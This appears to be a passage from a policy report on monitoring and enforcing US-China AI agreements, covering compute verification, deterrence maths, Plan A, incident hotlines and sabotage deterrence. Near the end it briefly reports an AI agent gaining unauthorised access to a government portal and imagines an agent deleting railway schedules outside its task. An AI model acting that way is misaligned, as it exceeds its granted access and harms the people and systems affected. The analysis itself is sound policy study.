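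A second inspection of the flagged sites would make accusations much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 3.2 guilty sites and 0.5 innocent ones will fail both, so 87% of the remaining accusations will be correct. However, the chance of missing any given guilty site rises from 10% to 19%. The improvement would be smaller if both inspections were prone to the same error, such as misreading the power use of an unusual but legal project.

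Passing an inspection is stronger evidence of innocence than failing one is of guilt. A site that passes its first inspection has a 0.2% chance of being guilty. But one round of inspections has only a 66% chance of catching all four guilty sites, and missing a single site could be enough to break an agreement.

Nuclear inspectors use cheap methods to find suspicious sites and more thorough ones to investigate them. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI monitors could similarly ask for an explanation first, then conduct a focused investigation, and demand a temporary shutdown only if doubts remained. Nuclear checks can take a long time. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries under its stronger rules. Whether an AI agreement could tolerate such delays depends on how quickly a cheater could gain a decisive advantage.

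### What compute monitoring misses

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. A data centre with 1,000 chips would look much like a hospital from above. Faster chips have a similar effect, because the same compute fits into a smaller building. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on compute would allow increasingly capable models, while a limit lowered to keep pace would become harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of monitoring to fail.

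A country that steals a finished model does not need to train one. It still needs chips to run the model. To use it as a large force of artificial researchers, the country would need a great many chips, which monitors might notice. But a few copies might be enough for a damaging cyberattack, and monitors would be unlikely to find the small number of chips those copies would need.

Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run by training it further on particular tasks, giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limits this further training to 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for the main run. At the speed used above, a site with 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in three days. Better tools might need almost no extra training, so counting chips would not detect the change.

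For these reasons, Baker and colleagues do not expect monitoring to keep a dangerous capability out of reach forever. They think its role is to oversee the most advanced systems while they still need large data centres, giving governments time to prepare defences before smaller developers can build equivalent systems.

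## When monitoring is enough to hold an agreement together

An agreement can survive monitoring that sometimes misses a violation, as long as each government expects to lose more than it would gain by cheating. Arms control specialists use the word "breakout" for a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. The response window is the time the other party has to react before the advantage becomes decisive. Monitoring has to reveal a breakout within that window.

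### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a country gains by cheating if its rival does not find out in time, and L what it loses if the rival does, both compared with keeping the agreement. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL on average. Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which is the same as

p ≥ G/(G + L)

If G is 3 and L is 6, the threshold is one third. A government with a one-third chance of being caught would gain nothing on average by cheating, even though it would probably get away with it.

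The monthly chance of detection needed for a one-in-three chance of catching a cheater depends on the length of the window. If that monthly chance, m, stays constant, a cheater escapes detection for 12 months with probability (1 − m)¹². Setting this equal to two thirds gives m = 3.3%. For a four-month window, m has to be 9.6%. Governments also need time to check the evidence and act on it. If that takes two months of the window, the required monthly chance rises only to 4.0% for the 12-month window, but to 18% for the four-month window.

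These figures are enough to deter a government that weighs the odds according to the formula. One that cheats anyway, perhaps because it values the prize more than its rival realised, would still succeed two times out of three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would require a 17% chance of detection each month over a 12-month window, or 44% over a four-month window.

The loss L has to be one the rival would actually impose. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, cheating is worth 5 to the cheater, and mutual building is worth 1 to each side. If detection leads the rival to start building too, G and L are both 2, and the threshold is 50%. If the rival would only complain, L is close to zero, and even near-certain detection would not deter cheating. In a stag hunt, G is negative, so monitoring only has to assure each side that the other is complying.

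### Why openness can undo an agreement

Rivals rarely agree on arms control, which suggests that better monitoring is not always available. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the rarity to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show the inspecting side where to attack or how weak the other side is.

In their model, if this trade-off did not exist, two rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a rival would notice cheating at once. The cheater would arm, and the rival would respond, as quickly as they would have with no agreement. The rival would therefore be no worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of arming for as long as the agreement lasted. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare, and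 something must also stop countries from opening up to monitoring.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because it feared they would expose military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit the building of battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The superpowers likewise relied on satellites at first, and agreed to inspections only when these seemed unlikely to reveal much beyond whether they were complying.

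Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The inspections that did take place never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness. Openness therefore also carried a security risk from a country that was not party to the dispute.

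The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off appeared in these races but did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Domestic critics of arms control also blocked agreements, though Coe and Vaynman reply that these critics had an argument only because adequate inspections were unacceptable.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply similar reasoning to technology with both civilian and military uses, which is almost all technology. They ask how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and a closer look reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply embedded. Agreements are therefore hardest to reach when both are true.

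Satellites can find most large data centres, so a limit on their number could be monitored from a distance, much like the limits on battleships. A limit on what the chips are used for would require access to buildings that may hold a bank's records, an unreleased model and an intelligence agency's work. Inspectors could learn how to copy the model, or which cooling pipes their government could cut to sabotage the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. This suggests that China would find inspections harder to accept than the United States would, although companies own many of China's data centres too.

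The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would soften the trade-off by giving inspectors answers without the underlying data. But any remaining limits on access would still make violations harder to detect. Suppose the most intrusive inspections that both countries will accept have a 6% chance of finding a violation each month. They would have a 52% chance of finding it over 12 months, well above the one-third threshold, but only a 22% chance over four months, which is low enough that a country would gain by cheating.

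### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan argues that the window would shorten during a pause even if both countries kept their word. In his model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Both countries then stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. The leader's visible lead stays the same, but it would have less time to react.

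Gan's payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 from a completed pause and 1.0 from a race. A country gets 3.2 from a breakout that its rival does not answer in time, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, which gives a detection threshold of 32%. Each country gets 1.5 more from the agreement than from racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. The table shows how the cost of deterrence rises towards that limit.

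| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

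Three changes would make the agreement last longer or shorter:

- If the follower also matched the leader's safety research, a completed pause would be safer and worth more to both. Gan cuts its risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.
- If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until at least month 31.8. Deterrence does not fail at that point. Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and after month 31.8 a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all.
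- If the leader needed one month to restart its programme after detecting a breakout, the date would move from 18.9 to 14.8. With a two-month delay, it would move to 10.9.

The shrinking window follows from the growth of compute, but the dates depend on numbers Gan chose. He has no evidence for the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. He also fixed the leader's breakout window at 12 months instead of deriving it.

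The assumed growth of compute looks somewhat fast. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, the capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months. A pause might slow growth further, since companies would have less reason to buy chips. If compute stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking.

Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, for instance in a cyberattack.

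The monitoring cost is the least certain input. It covers only resources, and Coe and Vaynman consider the budget for inspections negligible compared with the cost of arming. If they are right, the countries in Gan's model could afford much more monitoring than he allows. But the model leaves out the security risk of openness, which may matter more than the expense. Gan's limit of 1.5 makes more sense as a limit on how much exposure a government will accept than on how much it will spend.

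The threat to restart also has to be believable. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. Gan's simulation puts it at 80%, and at that level the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout. The game becomes chicken, and no amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows the leader would keep waiting. Fear of catastrophe can therefore weaken the threat that enforces an agreement, even as it makes governments want one. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement would hold only from then until month 10.4.

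### Rivals of equal strength

The window is shorter when the follower depends less on copying. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at Gan's original cost, but one could start at half that cost.

China is somewhere between this case and Gan's main example, in which the follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, which under Gan's assumptions would give it about 0.38 of the leader's research capacity. Gan works out cases on either side of this figure. Cooperation lasts until month 8.0 when the follower has 0.27 of the leader's capacity, and until month 2.5 when it has 0.42.

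If the two countries are also level in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the window is zero unless a breakout needs a larger lead to be decisive. Gan measures this lead in months of progress at full speed. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. If compute doubled every nine months instead of six, the same formula would extend cooperation in the 12-month case to about month 17.

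Equality could still make an agreement easier to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A pause that freezes the gap would keep China in second place for as long as it lasts. Letting China catch up first would remove the objection, but it would leave each side less time to respond to a breakout.

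### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under a shared limit until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there until 2040, and then go further. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier.

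*Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries would check on each other without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. By the plan's estimates, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

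By Gan's figures, Plan A fails by a wide margin. Its pause lasts 60 months, about twice as long as the most favourable case above. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 gives the leader a window of about one month, and enough monitoring to sustain the agreement would cost each country six times what it gains from it. The window would be about two weeks if the rivals were level and 12 months' progress were decisive, which is closer to what Plan A intends.

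The comparison is less damaging to Plan A than it looks. It assumes that compute grows a thousandfold in five years, which chip factories and power grids may not allow. It also assumes that a secret programme shares in that growth, which Plan A tries to prevent by sending every new chip to an audited site. A hidden stock of old chips would not grow, so it would become a shrinking share of the total. How well Plan A does in Gan's test therefore depends mainly on whether its register of chips works.

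Even a good register would not show what happens inside the audited sites. Dean and Larsen, who helped write the plan, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that strong audits could measure how companies use their compute to within about 6%, even if the companies tried to deceive the auditors. An error of that size could hide four times as much compute as the untraced chips provide, and the amount hidden would grow with total compute. The audit technology is also unfinished. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), David (in Somerville) judged that a treaty to pause training at that time would probably mean shutting data centres down.

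Plan A would also pause at a more advanced stage than the one Gan models, when AI can do the work of the best scientists rather than when it can automate machine-learning engineering. A secret programme starting from that stage would have much better artificial researchers, so the decade that Plan A allows for hidden chips may be too generous.

#### Publishing the research

Plan A would largely abolish the secrecy of AI companies. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, roughly estimates that if companies published their training code and algorithms, the wider world would have 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, but a secret project could use 38% of all progress in AI. If a closed group of auditors saw everything and released only edited reports, the figures would be 40% and 24%. If almost nothing left the group, they would be 0%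 and 7%.

These are guesses, but they describe the same trade-off as Coe and Vaynman's, except that the information Plan A reveals would help a cheater more than an attacker, which is unusual. The co-author accepts this because a secret project would still be short of chips, which are easier to guard than ideas. For the same reason, Plan A lets compute grow but holds back algorithms.

#### An open breakout

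Compute that keeps growing during an agreement creates a different danger. A government could expel the inspectors and use its data centres to race. Its rival would know at once, but both would now have far more compute than when they signed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* attributes this objection to the researcher Tom Davidson and describes the extra compute as "dry tinder". Plan A's co-author agrees that it could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown.

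The plan addresses this by building the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites against the other, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them, and both would return to smaller stocks of chips agreed in advance. This would make L very large. But both governments would have to put some of their most valuable property within a rival's reach. Patell and Guest doubted that the United States would accept even their milder version, which would put the chips in a third country.

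A different kind of agreement would leave a secret project less to build on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limiting the size of training runs, tracking chips and banning research that leads towards superintelligence. They think these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI could weaken them and that the political will does not yet exist. A ban on research would slow the spread of ideas to a secret project, though it would be harder to verify than the number of chips.

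#### How long the agreement would last

Even if the plan is signed, its co-author sees about a 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the other parties or comes close enough to force them to respond. A colleague gives an agreement of this kind a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. The record of nuclear agreements makes that believable. The 2015 deal with Iran lasted about two years before the United States began to withdraw, while the START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for decades before the last of them expired in February 2026.

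An agreement can also fail without a breakout if the parties cannot resolve a dispute over what inspectors have found. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but gives them no procedures for making decisions. If 5% of a Chinese data centre's electricity were unaccounted for, destroying a data centre in Canada in response would be absurd, but the two governments would still have to agree on what to do.

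## Hotlines, incident notices and other confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that make misunderstandings less likely without limiting what either side can build. Two governments arguing over a data centre's unexplained electricity use, for example, need a quick way to ask each other questions. They would need one even without a treaty, because the effects of an AI accident can cross a border in minutes. In the games described earlier, these measures change what each side believes about the other but not the payoffs. This makes them easier to accept than a limit on chips, but a government determined to race can accept them all and keep racing.

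### Cold War models

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate faster. It opened in August 1963 and carried typed text rather than speech, which gave translators time to work and prevented mishearing. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier sent aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders where the aircraft were going, so that they would not think the United States was joining the war.

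A hotline between leaders cannot help a captain avoid a collision with a rival's warship fifty metres away. In the 1960s, American and Soviet naval crews shadowed each other at close range and pointed guns at each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to stop simulating attacks, signal their manoeuvres, and give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of warships or their weapons, and most of its rules did not cover submerged submarines, because both navies wanted to hide their movements.

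A less famous agreement from 1971 is closer to what the United States and China now want for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. It is fairly easy to tell when that promise applies, but AI incidents range from a chatbot's bad advice to an attack on a power grid, so governments would have to decide which ones to report.

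### Proposals for AI

Some of the best-known proposed confidence-building measures for AI come from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, the researcher Lauren Kahn and Paul Scharre, writing in various combinations since 2020. Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Navies have already had trouble with uncrewed craft, as in December 2016, when a Chinese ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines and China kept it for five days. A crew can apologise, back off or call for instructions, whereas an autonomous boat acts as programmed. Rules on how such craft behave near other vessels, and markings that identify them as autonomous, would make them easier to predict. But armed forces would not want to reveal exactly what makes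 their machines fire.

Another proposal is to give notice of tests. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to announce long-range missile launches at least a day ahead, because the other side will detect the missile on radar and might mistake it for an attack. Notice of an exercise with a swarm of drones would make sense for the same reason. The case is weaker for training a model, which a rival normally can't see and so can't mistake for an attack. Notice could still help before the release of a model that is good at hacking, because the rival would have time to protect its hospitals and banks. But the sender would give up an advantage, which makes this kind of notice harder to agree on.

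The third proposal is that nuclear powers keep people in control of any decision to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. A machine set to launch automatically on such a warning would have launched. Nuclear powers would give up little by promising human control, since none is known to want a machine to make this decision alone. But the promise would be nearly impossible to verify, and a person could still decide to launch because of a warning from an AI system.

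### Talks between the United States and China

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round under Biden.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The statement's main value was that Xi endorsed it, since it set up no further meetings or checks.

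Unofficial contacts continued. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the technology specialist R. David Edelman draws on his seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and discusses both countries' concerns about AI-assisted hacking and biological risks. Such meetings let specialists test ideas that officials cannot yet propose, but participants cannot commit their governments.

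Trump and Xi decided to resume official talks during Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Liu (2026) was more guarded. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, she compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both promised stability but meant different things by it. The motives for talking were also disputed. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage in AI.

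On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Later that week, Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel in Washington.

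The two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026". These small differences are less serious than what both texts leave out. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

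The Chinese list of results also includes a military agreement that is not specific to AI. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A cyberattack by an AI agent could fall under either arrangement, and the two sides might choose different ones.

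### What happened in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a November 10 speech in which Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

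Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). That account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, a working incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

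The claim of a military agreement rests on Bessent's remark to CNBC the next day, reported by AsiaOne, about keeping people involved in military decisions. Such an agreement would cover far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since it includes an officer who has twenty seconds to approve a list of targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

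By early December there seems to have been no public confirmation that the dialogue held a separate November session or that the channel was open. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they promised. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### An AI agent of unknown origin

The channel would be most useful in an incident whose cause is unclear. A mild incident of this kind has already occurred between friendly countries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026.

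Suppose an AI agent starts deleting freight schedules on a Chinese railway network. It runs on rented servers in Singapore and behaves like a model sold by an American company. It could be part of an American military attack, a company's agent acting outside its task, a criminal's tool, or an imitation of the American model by someone who wants to cause trouble.

If an AI agent affected Chinese systems, China's first message to Washington would have to give the time, the systems affected, and the network addresses and account details that its engineers had recovered. China would then ask whether the agent was American and whether anyone could stop it. The person who answered would not know, and would have to wake someone at the AI company to find the account in its records and shut it down. If the agent was running on downloaded weights, there would be no account to shut down, and both governments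 might be unable to stop it. Unlike the 1963 hotline, a channel for AI therefore needs companies on call as well as officials.

Officials with the right authority also need to be involved. Bessent and He led the September talks, but as treasury secretary and vice-premier for economic policy, they do not run their countries' cyber defences. Technical staff on both sides would need to be able to exchange evidence without waiting for a minister.

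Either side might still stay silent. If China asked for help, it would reveal that the attack was working and how much its engineers could see. If the United States answered, it might reveal what its companies record about their customers, or admit fault before it knew the facts. China has also been hard to reach during past disputes. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If Beijing withholds communication when relations are bad, the channel may fail when it is needed.

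China might also disbelieve a denial. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister told Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, after Kennedy had seen photographs of the missile sites. Suppose China initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the railway attack is deliberate. The table gives invented but plausible chances of three American responses, and what China should believe after each.

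| American response in the first few hours | Chance if the attack is deliberate | Chance if it is not | Beijing's new belief that it is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| A denial only | 65% | 50% | 36% |
| A denial, with records and help in stopping the agent | 5% | 40% | 5% |

A bare denial makes Beijing slightly more suspicious, because an innocent government would often have offered more. Silence does the most damage. Without a channel, Beijing might have attributed silence to the difficulty of finding the right person, so an unanswered channel could be worse than none. Regular tests and a promise to acknowledge every message within an hour, even with "we are still checking", would remove much of this danger. An American warning sent before China had noticed anything would be even more convincing, because attackers rarely warn their targets.

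### Can talks replace limits?

Talks let leaders look responsible without giving anything up. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and made no arms control commitments. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said, "We need much more than rhetoric" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

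The worry is stronger for AI because some American officials do not want the talks to lead to limits. After the September agreement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Leaders might even take more risks if they came to rely on a working hotline to get them out of trouble.

Defenders of confidence-building measures reply that arms limits have often begun with such measures. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement came one day before the first American-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles. But diplomats had been negotiating both sets of limits for years, and in each case the same thaw in relations probably produced both the limits and the smaller measure.

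The rules on European military exercises are a better example, because they introduced inspections of a kind that a later treaty needed. In Helsinki in 1975, 35 countries agreed to announce manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold and allowed on-site inspections that the host could not refuse, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades. The following year, the Soviet Union accepted inspections in a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles.

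The American and Chinese armed forces have had an agreement to consult on safety at sea since 1998, and it has led to no limits on either navy. Confidence-building measures seem to lead to limits when both governments already want limits, and an AI channel could help by giving officials practice in exchanging evidence about models and data centres. But it took eleven years to get from the Helsinki Final Act to the Stockholm Document, and many experts expect AGI sooner than that.

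## Deterrence: threatening to stop a rival's project

A government that expects its rival to build AGI before diplomats can agree on limits might try to deter the rival by threatening to wreck its project. Deterrence by retaliation means threatening to hurt the other side afterwards, even if its action succeeds, as when a country that fears invasion threatens to bomb the invader's cities. The country could also fortify its border to convince the invader that an attack would fail, which is called deterrence by denial.

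Either way, the rival still has a choice. A state that launches a preventive attack has given up on influencing that choice, and uses force now because it expects to be weaker or less safe later. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller distinguishes this from a pre-emptive attack, in which a state tries to strike first against an enemy that is about to attack. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. Bombing a data centre because of what its owner might build there next year would be preventive.

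### Why mutual assured destruction held

Mutual assured destruction means that each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. In the 1950s this ability was not secure. American bombers sat on a limited number of bases, where a surprise attack might have destroyed most of them, and this gave each side a reason to strike first. Missile submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960, removed much of that incentive because no attacker could expect to find them all.

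The trigger for retaliation was also hard to mistake. As Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, each side could tolerate the other owning nuclear weapons, because only a launch called for a response. Radar and satellites could detect a launch in time and show who was responsible. Both governments knew that retaliation was very likely to get through. Even this system could produce false warnings, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1983.

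### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapted the idea to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of this would discourage such bids. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The possible responses escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities.

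The name makes MAIM sound more like nuclear deterrence than it is. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while sabotage would come before the rival had finished its project, so MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action pre-emption, though by Mueller's definitions it would often be a preventive attack.

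For MAIM to keep the peace, a state must be able to see a rival nearing dominance and disable its project. The rival must also believe the threat and expect not to be attacked if it holds back.

#### Seeing the danger in time

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that labs will approach this line gradually. If AI does half of a lab's research one year and two-thirds the next, an attack would not seem justified in any particular week. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

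Abecassis also thinks a recursion might run too fast for outsiders to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections. A year would give a rival time to investigate, protest and escalate one step at a time, but with only three weeks it would have to decide whether to attack on suspicion.

Inspections would help reveal violations, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't see the violations it is threatening to punish. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

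Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have not said how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a lab could cross the line in private, perhaps without realising it. In a close race, each government would risk waiting too long or attacking a project that was not dangerous.

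#### Disabling the project

The argument that sabotage would work is that AI development is vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that sabotage would stop a project, because the owner could rebuild a damaged data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis adds that a developer could restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In the strategy games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI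 projects and neither stops, though he admits that the sample is small. After Israel bombed and destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by putting far more effort into a secret weapons programme.

The effect of delaying one project depends on whether its rival is delayed too. Suppose the leader is 12 months from superintelligence and the follower is 18 months away. If the follower's sabotage cuts the leader's speed by a third, the leader also needs 18 months and they finish together. But if each cuts the other's speed by a third, they need 18 and 27 months, and the gap grows from six months to nine. Mutual sabotage could therefore leave more time for safety research without helping the weaker side catch up.

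The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if the sabotage would be effective. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. It therefore loses little more by defying the threat. The detection threshold for arms control agreements, G/(G + L), applies here too, where G is what the state would gain from success and L is what it would lose through sabotage. If G is nine times L, sabotage has to work at least 90% of the time to deter the state.

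Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less provocative methods. That seems right, but it is an argument for slowing a rival down rather than for deterrence. Slowing rivals this way also makes a close race more dangerous, because both sides have a reason to start sabotage early when a few months could decide the winner.

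#### Believing the threat

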